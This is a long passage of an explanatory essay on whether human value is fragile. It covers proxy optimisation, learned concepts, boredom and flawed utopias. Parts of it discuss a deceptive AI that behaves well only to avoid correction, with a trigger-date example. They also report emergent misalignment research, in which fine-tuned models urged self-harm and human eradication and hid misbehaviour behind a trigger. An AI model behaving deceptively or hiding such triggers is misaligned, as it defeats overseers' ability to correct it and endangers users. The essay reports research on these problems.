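The two-good budget from the previous section shows why the dynamics matter. True value is a × b, but the proxy counts only a, so a maximiser spends the whole budget on a and achieves zero value. A quantilizer, which chooses at random from the options that score best, does better with the same proxy. On average, it achieves 19% of the best possible value if it chooses from the top tenth of all divisions of the budget, and 67% if it chooses from the top half.

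Two people can agree about an AI's values and disagree about whether human value is fragile. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take control will say it is, while someone who expects many AI services, with people fixing the worst mistakes, may say it isn't. Turner would rather they argued directly about which kinds of system people will build.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a measure of distance is missing. A "slightly wrong" goal is one that is close to the right goal, and closeness depends on how we describe goals. For example, deleting "not" from "do not harm people" changes one word but reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Goals that seem nearly identical to people may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and vice versa.

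Wentworth wanted to keep the dynamics out of the definition of fragility. Once we know which distance measures human value is fragile under, we can apply the answer to many scenarios by asking which measure fits each one. If one AI takes over, its own concepts probably determine which outcomes count as similar. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, outcomes might count as similar if they yield similar profits.

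### Steep and flat directions

To show what an answer might look like, Wentworth suggested starting from the best possible state of the world and asking how fast value drops in each direction. Near a smooth peak, the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this drop. Its eigenvectors are the directions to examine, and the size of each eigenvalue measures how sharply value curves downwards along that direction.

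Suppose that people's comfort depends on heating and clothing. Let x be the amount by which heating exceeds its ideal level, and let y be the same for clothing:

V(x, y) = 100 − 5(x + y)² − 0.05(x − y)²

Heating and clothing both make people warmer, so the total matters a lot and the mix hardly matters. The Hessian has −10.1 on its diagonal and −9.9 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are −20 in the direction where heating and clothing rise together and −0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls.

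| State the proxy likes best | Distance from the ideal | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal heating and clothing | 0 | 100 |
| Heating 2 too high, clothing 2 too low | 2.83 | 99.2 |
| Heating 2 too high, clothing 2 too high | 2.83 | 20 |

The two errors are equally large, but one causes a hundred times as much loss as the other. The loss also depends on limits on what the optimiser can do. If total warmth were held constant, the optimiser could change only the mix of heating and clothing, and even five units too much heating and five too little clothing would leave comfort at 95.

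The steep direction is more dangerous when the proxy misplaces the peak, but not when it gets the slope wrong by a constant amount. Suppose the proxy equals V plus a mistaken bonus of 2 points for each unit of distance in one direction. In the steep direction, the optimiser moves only 0.1 units before going further would lose more comfort than the bonus adds, and comfort falls by 0.1. In the flat direction, it moves 10 units and comfort falls by 10. Using Wentworth's model therefore requires asking Turner's question about which errors to consider.

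Wentworth himself said the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it describes only states near the peak, and a powerful optimiser with a faulty goal may end up far from it.

### Whether learned concepts are human ones

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning distance measures. Simple hand-written rules for recognising images or speech would be very fragile, yet trained systems do both well. Wentworth was unconvinced, because a system can predict images accurately without measuring similarity the way people do. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, suggest that many systems measure it differently. Shah attributed this to the training data, and predicted that a system that could also touch and hear things, and see the effects of its own actions, would acquire roughly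 the human concept of a tree.

Wentworth accepted this about trees, but he doubted that it would carry over to values and asked how anyone could check. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth thought that a prediction nobody could verify was useless for safety. Another commenter objected that verification is only a means to saving the world. Wentworth replied by comparing the problem to designing the largest bridge in the world. An engineer would want to simulate that bridge, even if smaller ones of the same type had stood up.

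Both attitudes are reasonable for different purposes. Shah's evidence should affect anyone's estimate of the risk, but a person who was 90% sure that a system had learned human values would still have good reason not to give it irreversible control. Shah thought that freezing a learned representation of human values and then greatly increasing the system's abilities was reasonably likely to end badly. He expected systems to keep learning, and preferred an AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant does, to one that guesses people's values and maximises the guess. Wentworth doubted that this avoids the difficulty, because nobody has a precise account of helping or wanting either.

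### Errors that people can correct, and errors they cannot see

One learned value might limit the damage from errors in the others. Steve Byrnes, a commenter on Grace's essay, pointed out that an AI which understood and respected people's desire for autonomy would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct its other mistakes, even if it became powerful very quickly. Turner liked this suggestion because people would go on steering the future through the AI. It would also make respect for autonomy far more important than the AI's other values, so an error there would be much more dangerous than, for example, poor taste in music.

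Evan Hubinger, who studies how training can produce unintended goals, thinks Grace's argument mostly works for an AI that pursues an imperfect copy of the intended goal but fails for a deceptive one. An AI that behaves well only so that people won't change it gets good training scores whatever its actual goal is, so training no longer limits how far that goal is from the intended one. In the 2021 interview, Filan gave the example of a goal to play nice until it is definitely 2023 and then go wild. Such a system's goal is far from the intended one but appears close to it. Grace agreed that this looked like a real problem and had no firm view on how hard the problem would be to avoid.

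Carlsmith worries that the usual example, a paperclip maximiser, makes fragility look more obvious than it is. Even a relaxed pursuit of paperclips produces little that people value, but a love of paperclips is much more than slightly different from human values. He contrasts it with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly distorted idea of each. In ordinary situations, this AI might do nearly everything that a correctly trained AI would do. He thinks it is an open question how much optimisation it would take for their behaviour to diverge substantially.

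His example of average and total utilitarianism shows how this can happen. If the population is fixed, the same actions maximise both average and total wellbeing. But if a billion people each have a wellbeing of 80, adding another billion at 60 would raise the total by 75% and lower the average to 70. The two views disagree only once the optimiser can create people.

### How well language models predict human judgements

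Grace and Shah's optimism about learned concepts can now be partly tested, because language models can answer questions about what people approve of. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating.

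GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. Three models from later in 2025 did better than at least 98% of the participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own ratings. A woman who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus, but knows that most people dislike it, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings are largely reports of a shared norm, but they also suggest asking people to guess the average. The results cover only everyday American manners, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI's knowledge of human norms will probably have large gaps.

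The rare large errors are more worrying. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it at 7.72, a difference of 4.70. If an AI used such estimates as its goal, the earlier limit of twice the largest error would guarantee nothing, because twice 4.70 is more than the whole scale.

Among the ten scenarios with the largest errors, GPT-4.5 rates running in one's own room highest, at 8.03, but people rate it 5.15. People rate reading in class highest, at 7.89, so choosing by the model's estimates would lose 2.74 points, about four times its average error. These ten scenarios were picked for their large errors, but a strong optimiser also ends up with the worst cases, because it selects options that the model overrates.

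Asking a second model would help less than one might hope, because the four models' errors were all positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.60. For example, all four overrated kissing at the movies and underrated mumbling there.

A model can also answer moral questions accurately without a separate representation of morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 models and finds that, in the components it measures, they process moral, other normative and descriptive examples through a shared pathway. Removing the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) identified in this pathway reduced the models' preference for the right answer by a fifth to a quarter. The effect was at least as large for other norms as for moral ones. People may also use some of the same machinery for manners and morals,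 so this doesn't show that the models' concepts are alien. But it makes it harder to identify one part of a model that contains the human idea of goodness.

These results don't show how the match would hold up if an AI used its estimates to redesign the world. Strimling and colleagues tested a fixed list of familiar scenes and did not search for new scenes that the models would overrate. Reward models face some pressure of this kind, but the evidence from them, described in the previous section, is mixed. A direct test may be impossible for the most extreme options, because it requires human answers to compare with, and people have no settled opinions about arrangements of matter that nobody has imagined.

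### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An AI could predict human judgements perfectly and still have different goals. This distinction is central to the dispute that Matthew Barnett began with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now consider alignment easier than they once did. He accepts that they always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he thinks they also expected that an explicit function for rating how good each outcome is would be hard to obtain.

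Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to supplying a specification of human values. People can ask it whether an outcome is good, and it answers about as sensibly as an average person. This takes more than understanding human values, since an AI that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett claims only that people now have a reasonable specification to put into a machine that would care about those values, not that GPT-4 itself cares about them.

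Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. The difficulty, he said, is getting something so complicated into the AI's preferences. His colleague Rob Bensinger said that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody would call this progress on alignment. Other commenters thought the comparison was unfair because a language model built into an AI could have all the relevant context and keep up with the AI's reasoning.

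Barnett seems right that a model people can consult makes some errors much less likely. Nobody has to remember to list consciousness as a value if the model's answers already reflect that people care about it. But in this dispute, "human values" can mean either what people say when asked, which GPT-4 can often reproduce, or what they would want after much more thought. Yudkowsky's original argument includes people's standards for revising their values, and a good match with present opinions is weaker evidence about where those standards would lead.

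Behaviour gives some evidence about a model's preferences as well as its knowledge. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, concedes that GPT-4 might be faking its good behaviour or predicting morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that its alignment generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do, but he doesn't infer that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align. Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's argument, was willing to say that current language models care about people's preferences. He thinks the important question is whether they would still do so in new situations and under much more optimisation pressure.

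Researchers can at least distinguish between kinds of answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents models with situations in which an observer could report someone, and asks separately whether reporting is morally right, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. A model could answer the first two questions correctly and still answer the third badly. The third answer is also only a stated intention, and a model might act differently when it uses tools.

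### Narrow training and broad changes

If good behaviour generalises, bad behaviour might too. A team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to write code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

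Training the model on a few thousand examples of bad code made some of its answers hostile to people, so a small error in training data can cause a large error in values. This differs from both omitting a value entirely and learning values slightly inaccurately.

It is much less clear how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on either secure or insecure code. They gave each model 240 sentences to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code had the speaker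 track the person down with a gun.

Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The models tended to learn the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early preserved at least 90% of the coding skill with no statistically significant misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach, varying the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss.

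Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets, including incorrect advice as well as insecure code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and expressed each change as a share of the room for deterioration:

Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused most of the change. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's low score may be due to the training method, which left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched.

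Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test for a threshold above 200 billion. Their models trained on the insecure-code dataset scored zero on the original eight questions, which fits the earlier finding that this dataset rarely affects smaller models. However, the same models had become more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18 that the eight questions did not detect. Models with identical scores on those questions often differed a good deal in which behaviours had changed.

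The errors are also not random. Zhang and colleagues successfully used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This supports Wentworth's suggestion that the model's own representation helps determine which changes count as small. Superficial features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that an apparently rapid recovery after retraining largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

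These experiments show that training can make a model's values much worse, but the models were only answering prompts. How much of the future such values would destroy depends on what a far more powerful system would do with them, and on whether people would notice the change in time. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a particular trigger.

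## Boredom as a test case

Yudkowsky's best-known example of value fragility is a mind that lacks only boredom and replays one superb experience for ever. In an interview, he described a version in which an AI takes stars apart for raw materials and builds whole civilisations of minds that repeatedly live through the most exciting moment possible, a moment he thinks would be well worth having once.

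The example supports his argument only if a capable agent can do without boredom and if endless repetition is worth almost nothing.

Such a mind also might not replay anything. If it lacks only boredom, it still wants to make real discoveries, and replaying an old one would not satisfy that wish. However, it could satisfy the wish with very little effort, for example by calculating one more digit of π every second. Each digit would be new and correct, but most people would find this future about as dull as the replay.

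### Novelty at a middle level

In a separate essay on boredom, Yudkowsky ranks it with sympathy and consciousness as qualities for which losing any one would destroy most of the expected value of the future. He points out that people do not object to all repetition. Some processes, such as breathing and cell division, are so basic that nobody could avoid repeating them. Others, such as thinking and learning from evidence, are so general that they leave room for an immense variety of particular thoughts. He thinks people want novelty between these levels, in the activities that fill their days. Playing one level of a Super Mario game for ever would be boring, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Roughly, an activity is novel if it offers something to learn that earlier insights don't cover.

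Whether two activities count as the same depends on how closely you look. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game different until it learns to watch its own code running and sees the same routine evaluate every position. Its games have not changed, but it can now describe them all as one repeated procedure. He has a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would make his own activities seem repetitive in the same way, although he doesn't expect it to.

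A goal that includes boredom but sets it at the wrong level could be nearly as bad as one that omits it. Aliens who counted each new shade of pixel as a novelty might fill their civilisation with games that people would consider identical. Aliens with a stricter standard of novelty than ours might look at one day in one human life and ignore the rest as repetition. People would find those aliens' civilisation chaotic, because nobody in it would stay with a game long enough to play it well.

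Several of Yudkowsky's readers proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with things they do as a means to something else. For example, players rarely tire of making Mario jump, though they may tire of the game. The rule covers breathing and thinking, but it can't be complete, since many people are bored by jobs they do only for the money.

Yudkowsky's account describes how boredom should work in the long run. He says human boredom probably works differently, by responding to things like predictability and effort. He thinks evolution gave people boredom because it made them explore, and that they now want a small, steady amount of novelty for its own sake.

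### Whether a capable agent needs boredom

One reader argued that nearly any goal-directed system would develop boredom, because agents that get stuck doing the same thing fail to achieve their goals. A gold-mining machine, for example, would get bored of unprofitable research but not of digging. If this is right, leaving boredom out of an AI's goal does no harm, because the AI will acquire it anyway.

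Yudkowsky agrees that even a paperclip maximiser would explore. He expects it to put a lot of resources into research at first, and fewer as improvements become harder to find. At every stage it would repeat the best method it knew.

A small model supports him. Suppose an agent picks one option at each step. A known option gives a reward of k, and an untried one gives a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which stays fixed once the agent has tried it. If k is above 0.5, trying the new option gives k − 0.5 less on average than the known option in the first step. With probability 1 − k the new option turns out to be better, by (1 − k)/2 on average, so the expected gain in each later step is (1 − k)²/2.

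| Known option pays | Average cost of a trial | Average gain per later step | Later steps needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00125 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.00005 | 9,800 |

An agent whose current option yields 0.6 should try the alternative if it has at least two more steps to go, but if the current option yields 0.95, it should try the alternative only with more than 360 steps to go.

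With an unlimited supply of untried options and a million steps, the agent does best to keep trying new options until it finds one that gives a reward of about 0.999, which takes roughly 1,000 trials on average. It then repeats that option for the remaining 99.9% of its time. With 10,000 steps, it tries about 100 options and spends 99% of its time repeating the one it settles on. A longer future therefore leads to more total exploration but a smaller share of time spent exploring. Yudkowsky's examples concern very long futures.

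Another commenter wasn't worried about an AI that resembled humans but never got bored, because it would be too bad at open-ended tasks to take over. A third replied that designers who cared only about capability would give an AI boredom during its "childhood" and let it fade once the AI had learned more flexible ways of deciding when to try something new. That seems right, because an agent that can estimate the value of a trial, as in the table, doesn't need a feeling that pushes it to try things.

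### Worlds that keep changing

Exploration stops in this model because the payoffs never change. Suppose instead that after each step there is a 1% chance that all payoffs are redrawn, and that the agent notices when this happens. A discovery is then useful for only 99 further steps on average, so the agent settles for any option with a payoff above about 0.909. It tries an average of ten options between changes, which takes a tenth of its time, and it never stops exploring permanently.

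But the agent gains nothing from the changes themselves. Its average payoff is about 0.91, whereas an agent with a long future in a fixed world gets close to 1. If it became powerful enough to prevent the changes, it would prevent them and settle into a loop. Someone who wants novelty for its own sake might give something up to keep the world changing.

Competition could keep the future changing whether or not anyone wants that. A critic of Yudkowsky compared animals that seem to suffer from boredom, such as parrots and dogs, with animals that don't, such as spiders and sea urchins. The first group tend to have larger brains, longer lives, fewer offspring and more varied surroundings, so they have to learn. He concluded that competing intelligent agents would keep altering one another's surroundings, and that only agents that kept learning, and so could get bored, would remain powerful. On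 this view, endless replay is a danger only if one AI escapes competition entirely. His evidence about animals is weak, because he judged whether they suffered from boredom largely by whether they sat still, but his point about competition doesn't depend on it.

Competition can also destroy variety. In another discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter observed that beginners at a game have few coherent strategies and middling players have many, but the number shrinks again as play approaches perfection. Databases of perfect chess endgames are full of moves that win for no reason anyone can explain. Expert players can finish *Elden Ring*, a video game meant to take hours, in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and making small movements on the spot. When simulated organisms compete for limited resources, the winner is typically simple and copies itself quickly.

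The universe may be harder to exhaust than a game. The commenter's opponent pointed out that some mathematical problems have no general method of solution, so even a paperclip maximiser might never run out of interesting mathematics. The commenter answered that an agent can often avoid such problems or manage without solving them. Neither could show which view would hold in a universe full of competing AI systems.

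A civilisation could explore forever without giving anyone in it a varied life. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who spend all their time playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game yet discovered, while unconscious machines search for a better one. The players experience something new only when the machines find one.

### What boredom does to people

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or only his own. To Hanson, many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. When they want something new, such as a car or a promotion, he thought they want it for the status and not because they expect to learn from it. Yudkowsky replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. He doubted that such people eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema.

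*Because You Watched*, an article on streaming services, cites research showing that people tend to repeat their breakfast but look for variety at lunch and dinner. One of Yudkowsky's readers distinguished between players who enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times and players who need each new *Final Fantasy*. Another suggested that *Mario Kart* stays fresh because people play it with friends, who are much less predictable than the game. People seem to differ in how much novelty they want and where they want it, but this is far from showing that anybody wants none.

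Experiments have measured how strongly people avoid monotony. Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, had participants choose repeatedly between two buttons, with no reward for either. In the main condition, one button always showed the same picture, while the other drew from 449 pictures of ordinary objects. A second version used spoken words. Within a few dozen trials, participants were choosing the varied button about 80% of the time. Those who reported more boredom tended to avoid monotony more, although the correlation was modest (0.32 among 53 people).

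The varied button did not make the task enjoyable. Among 201 participants, average boredom rose from 35% before the task to 91% after it. Some of that increase is due to blocks in which both buttons were monotonous, but it still fits Yudkowsky's claim that small differences don't count as real novelty, because a person can learn very little from one neutral object after another.

In a further experiment, 148 people chose between sets of pictures of different sizes. Seiler and colleagues found that people preferred variety more strongly when choosing between sets of eight and one than between sets of 64 and eight, although the ratio is the same. They explain the choices by the entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of the pictures each person had actually seen. Each block had only 100 trials, too few for anyone to experience the full variety of a 64-picture set. But entropy differs from novelty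 in Yudkowsky's sense, since television static is extremely unpredictable yet contains nothing to learn.

Some psychologists have made much stronger claims about what people will do to avoid having nothing to do. In an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, participants spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and could press a button to give themselves an electric shock. *Is thinking really aversive?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that 57% never pressed it and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Since a shock probably lasted no more than a second or two, nearly everyone spent almost the whole session just thinking.

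A larger share of participants shocked themselves in the later studies reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, between 63% and 89%. In one of these studies, researchers helped some participants think pleasant thoughts and others think unpleasant ones. The second group enjoyed the session less, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many shocks they took. Escaping unpleasant thoughts is therefore unlikely to be the main motive.

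People may also leave a pleasant situation because it has gone on too long. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom* describes work in which people who got bored during a positive experience switched to a negative one. *On the Function of Boredom* argues that boredom exists to make people pursue other goals, even ones that may bring negative emotions. It notes that people who are easily bored are more prone to problem gambling, binge eating and drug abuse. These are correlations, but they are a reason to doubt that more boredom is always better.

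Curiosity also makes people look for novelty. According to *Boredom and curiosity*, effective information-seeking requires both curiosity, which draws people towards the new, and boredom, which drives them away from the old. A mind that lost its boredom but kept its curiosity might never replay anything. To get an endless loop, Yudkowsky has to remove the whole human preference for novelty, which is a larger change than removing one unpleasant feeling.

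This research shows that people dislike monotony, but none of it can show whether the loop would be worthless. The mind in the thought experiment doesn't dislike monotony, so its future would contain none of the distress that Seiler and colleagues measured.

### Whether boredom protects general ability

The first commenter on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* suggested that boredom might not be an arbitrary part of human value, and that people may find the loop horrifying because a civilisation that replays one experience does nothing to maintain its ability to avoid catastrophes. The commenter also suggested that human needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships could be ways of increasing attainable utility. Turner found this intriguing and thought it plausible that evolution had selected some values because they help people keep their power. But he did not know whether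 this makes the values themselves simple, or only the pressures that produced them.

An essay defending boredom on the forum LessWrong uses a toy model with a similar idea. An agent's situation at time t has a value V(t), which depends on how many future states the agent could reach. Its pleasure at each step is the change in V plus a constant, c. When the agent can't find an immediate improvement, the change is zero and only c remains. The agent then feels contented for ever if c is positive, but if c is negative, staying put is unpleasant and the agent will accept a temporary loss that might lead to something better. The essay argues that changing c from negative to positive would make the agent feel better about its situation without improving it.

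This gives people a good reason to keep boredom while they are still likely to be stuck somewhere mediocre. According to *The bright side of boredom*, people without boredom would remain trapped in unfulfilling situations and miss many rewarding experiences. They would probably also become worse at building red cubes, since they would persist too long with methods that didn't work. Removing only boredom from humans would therefore reduce their general ability somewhat.

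However, we can change the thought experiment so that repetition is safe. Suppose automatic systems deflect asteroids, repair themselves and keep every option open, while the inhabitants replay a single afternoon for a billion years. Most people would probably still object, which suggests that boredom matters for more than protecting ability, and that people want to use their abilities as well as keep them.

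### A civilisation that could stop

In the safe loop, attainable utility differs from attained value, the good an agent actually brings about. By human standards, the civilisation's attainable utility is high, since its energy and machines could support a varied future. If repetition is worth very little, its attained value is low. Its inhabitants don't want to do anything else. They are like the violinist who stays in bed while the orchestra's offer stands, though she, unlike them, may change her mind.

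Which kind of disaster this is, if it is one in Turner's sense at all, depends on who controls the loop.

| Situation | What people with human values could still achieve in that position | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The inhabitants have no wish for novelty but control their machines | A great deal | Not a catastrophe in Turner's sense |
| An AI runs the loop and stops anyone who interferes | Very little, and the same goes for most other goals | Objective catastrophe for people, though not for the AI |
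| The machines have decayed and nobody can restart them | Very little | Objective catastrophe |

In the first row, the inhabitants are doing extremely well by their own standards. Turner's claim that people with power can create value is true of them, but they won't create much value by their ancestors' standards.

Their ability also declines as they use up their resources. Suppose they have enough energy for 1,000 eras, a varied era is worth 1, and a loop is worth 1 in its first era and nothing afterwards. At the start, their attainable utility is 1,000. After 900 eras of replay, they have attained 1 and could attain another 100 by switching to varied eras. If they replay the loop until the energy runs out, they lose the other 999 gradually, not at any single moment.

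A similar choice comes up in defining existential catastrophe, an event that ruins humanity's long-term prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether the definition should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If the looping civilisation has a 1% chance of ever escaping the loop, and would do so early, its potential is still almost 1,000 but its expected value is only about 11. It has therefore lost very little potential but nearly all of its expected value. Expected value seems more useful for deciding whether to prevent the loop, and potential for deciding whether it is too late to escape.

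### Whether repetition is worthless

These figures assume that replays have no value after the first era. The table shows how much they depend on this assumption by comparing a loop with an equal number of new experiences, each as good as the original.

| Value of each replay | Value of 1,000 plays, as a share of 1,000 new experiences | The same for 1 million plays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
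| 90% of the play before | 1% | 0.001% |
| Always a fifth of the first play | 20% | 20% |
| As much as the first play | 100% | 100% |

Over a very long future, whether replays keep some minimum value matters far more than how quickly they lose value at first. For example, suppose a fifth of an experience's value is its pleasure, which counts in full every time, and the rest comes from learning or achieving something new. The loop would then be worth 20% of a varied future.

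Studies of ordinary experience find only mild effects of repetition. In *Experiencing beauty in everyday life*, people gave repeated experiences an average beauty rating of 4.23, compared with 4.5 for new ones. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes earlier research in which ratings fall as a stimulus repeats, and other research in which people come to like familiar things more. The results may differ because participants in the first kind of study give judgements throughout, while those in the second are exposed to the stimulus first and give judgements later. *A volitional account of aesthetic experience* observes that people will happily sing "Row, row, row your boat" over and over but feel no thrill at the punchline of an old joke. We can infer little from these findings about the billionth repetition of an experience.

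Interest also recovers with time. One reader noted that eating strawberries every six months may stay as enjoyable as ever. If people forget enough between repeats, a long rotation of good experiences could keep them from ever feeling bored, although they would eventually learn nothing new from it. This would satisfy someone who cares only about avoiding the feeling of boredom, but by Yudkowsky's standard the rotation would still be a loop.

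Variety also means giving up something good, because the mind in his example replays the best experience it could find. In the exploration model, the best option yields a reward of nearly 1, while an untried one yields 0.5 on average. A replay that kept 60% of its original value would therefore be better than a typical new experience. Constant change is better than repetition only if novelty itself has considerable value, and a mixture may well be better than either.

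Some people would accept the loop. One of Yudkowsky's readers saw no objection to collapsing into pure pleasure once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Another writer suggested that people might edit out their boredom when further progress could add very little to their lives. Critics answered that nobody should remove boredom before understanding why it is there, and that contentment with repetition would end further growth. The writer agreed that ending growth would be a real loss but thought the extra pleasure might eventually outweigh it.

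This disagreement is about what is valuable, so more facts about exploration won't resolve it. On a view that counts only pleasure, the loop may be the best future available, and leaving boredom out of an AI's goal would not be an error, but it would be a very serious error for someone who also values learning and achievement. Even then, the loss would be nearly total only if a happy replay had almost no value of its own. Yudkowsky appeals to that intuition with his example but gives little argument for it.

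## Human control without a good future

Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* uses the premise that people who have power can create value. This is true even of a civilisation that wastes its power on a loop. The argument that humans should keep control of the future because they will make it good therefore also needs the premise that people will use their power well.

### A utopia with an unnoticed flaw

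Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, which many people would be delighted to reach. At any time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can join whichever of many cultures they like. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future might fall far short of the best available, and that its inhabitants might never notice, because the flaw wouldn't make them discontented.

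The population might be the wrong size. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 90 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the smaller population scores 9 trillion and the larger one 100 trillion. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before adding. With a critical level of 20, the smaller population scores 7 trillion and the larger one −100 trillion. The larger population is about eleven times better than the smaller one on the total view but a disaster on the critical-level view. Nobody would complain in either case, because people who never exist can't protest and everyone who does exist has a life worth living.

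People could also make mistakes in how they treat digital beings, or minds that run on computers. Common-sense utopia includes very little suffering among digital beings, but people could wrong them in other ways. If people owned digital beings as they now own software, those beings might be much worse off than they could have been. Switching them off might amount to killing them, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. But if digital beings had full rights, a billion of them, doubling in number every year, would outnumber 100 billion humans within seven years and could then outvote them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this might lose nearly everything worthwhile if human values are distinctively important, but might do no harm if they aren't.

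The third mistake is about variety. Future people might work out what the best possible life is and then fill the universe with copies of it. Suppose that life is worth 100, and the average life in a varied population is worth 60. If every life counts in full, choosing variety loses 40% of the possible value. But if exact copies add nothing, a trillion of them are worth no more than one. Common-sense utopia has many cultures, so it avoids filling the universe with worthless copies but risks losing that 40%.

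These examples show that moral views disagree about common-sense utopia, but they don't show that it has any particular flaw. The total view and the critical-level view can't both be right about population, and someone who rejects both may see nothing wrong with 100 billion happy people. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation that also published Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, concedes that common sense favours the utopia. Intuitively, no future is so good that people should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. More modestly, the examples do show that a society can satisfy everyone in it and still have made an enormous mistake.

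### Past moral catastrophes

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from history. Since the invention of agriculture, they write, most people have lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid ranking by birth. These practices came from people's moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, and even the victims often didn't see that the practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a moral catastrophe is also happening today, and give the example of farming, which makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. That misery may be enough to cancel most of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

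They add that people with very different moral views would agree that something has gone badly wrong, though not about what. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, socialists to inequality, environmentalists to the loss of species, and many religious people to the spread of atheism. This list is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the views contradict one another, and if the opponents of abortion, for example, are mistaken, their alarm doesn't show that the world contains a catastrophe. But it does contain one if any of these views is right.

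The historical cases are better evidence that people with power often use it badly, but they also include some of the best evidence for Turner's premise. Slave-owning societies were able to abolish slavery, and many eventually did. An optimist could therefore say that people make terrible mistakes but correct them in the end.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a good reason not to rely on this. Much past progress happened because the victims campaigned for themselves through protests, strikes and persuasion. The chickens that humans kill, about 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist. Designers could also make digital beings that never complain. So self-advocacy probably can't correct the errors that remain. Wealth doesn't reliably correct them either. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, when people were much poorer, and by 2025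 humans were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.

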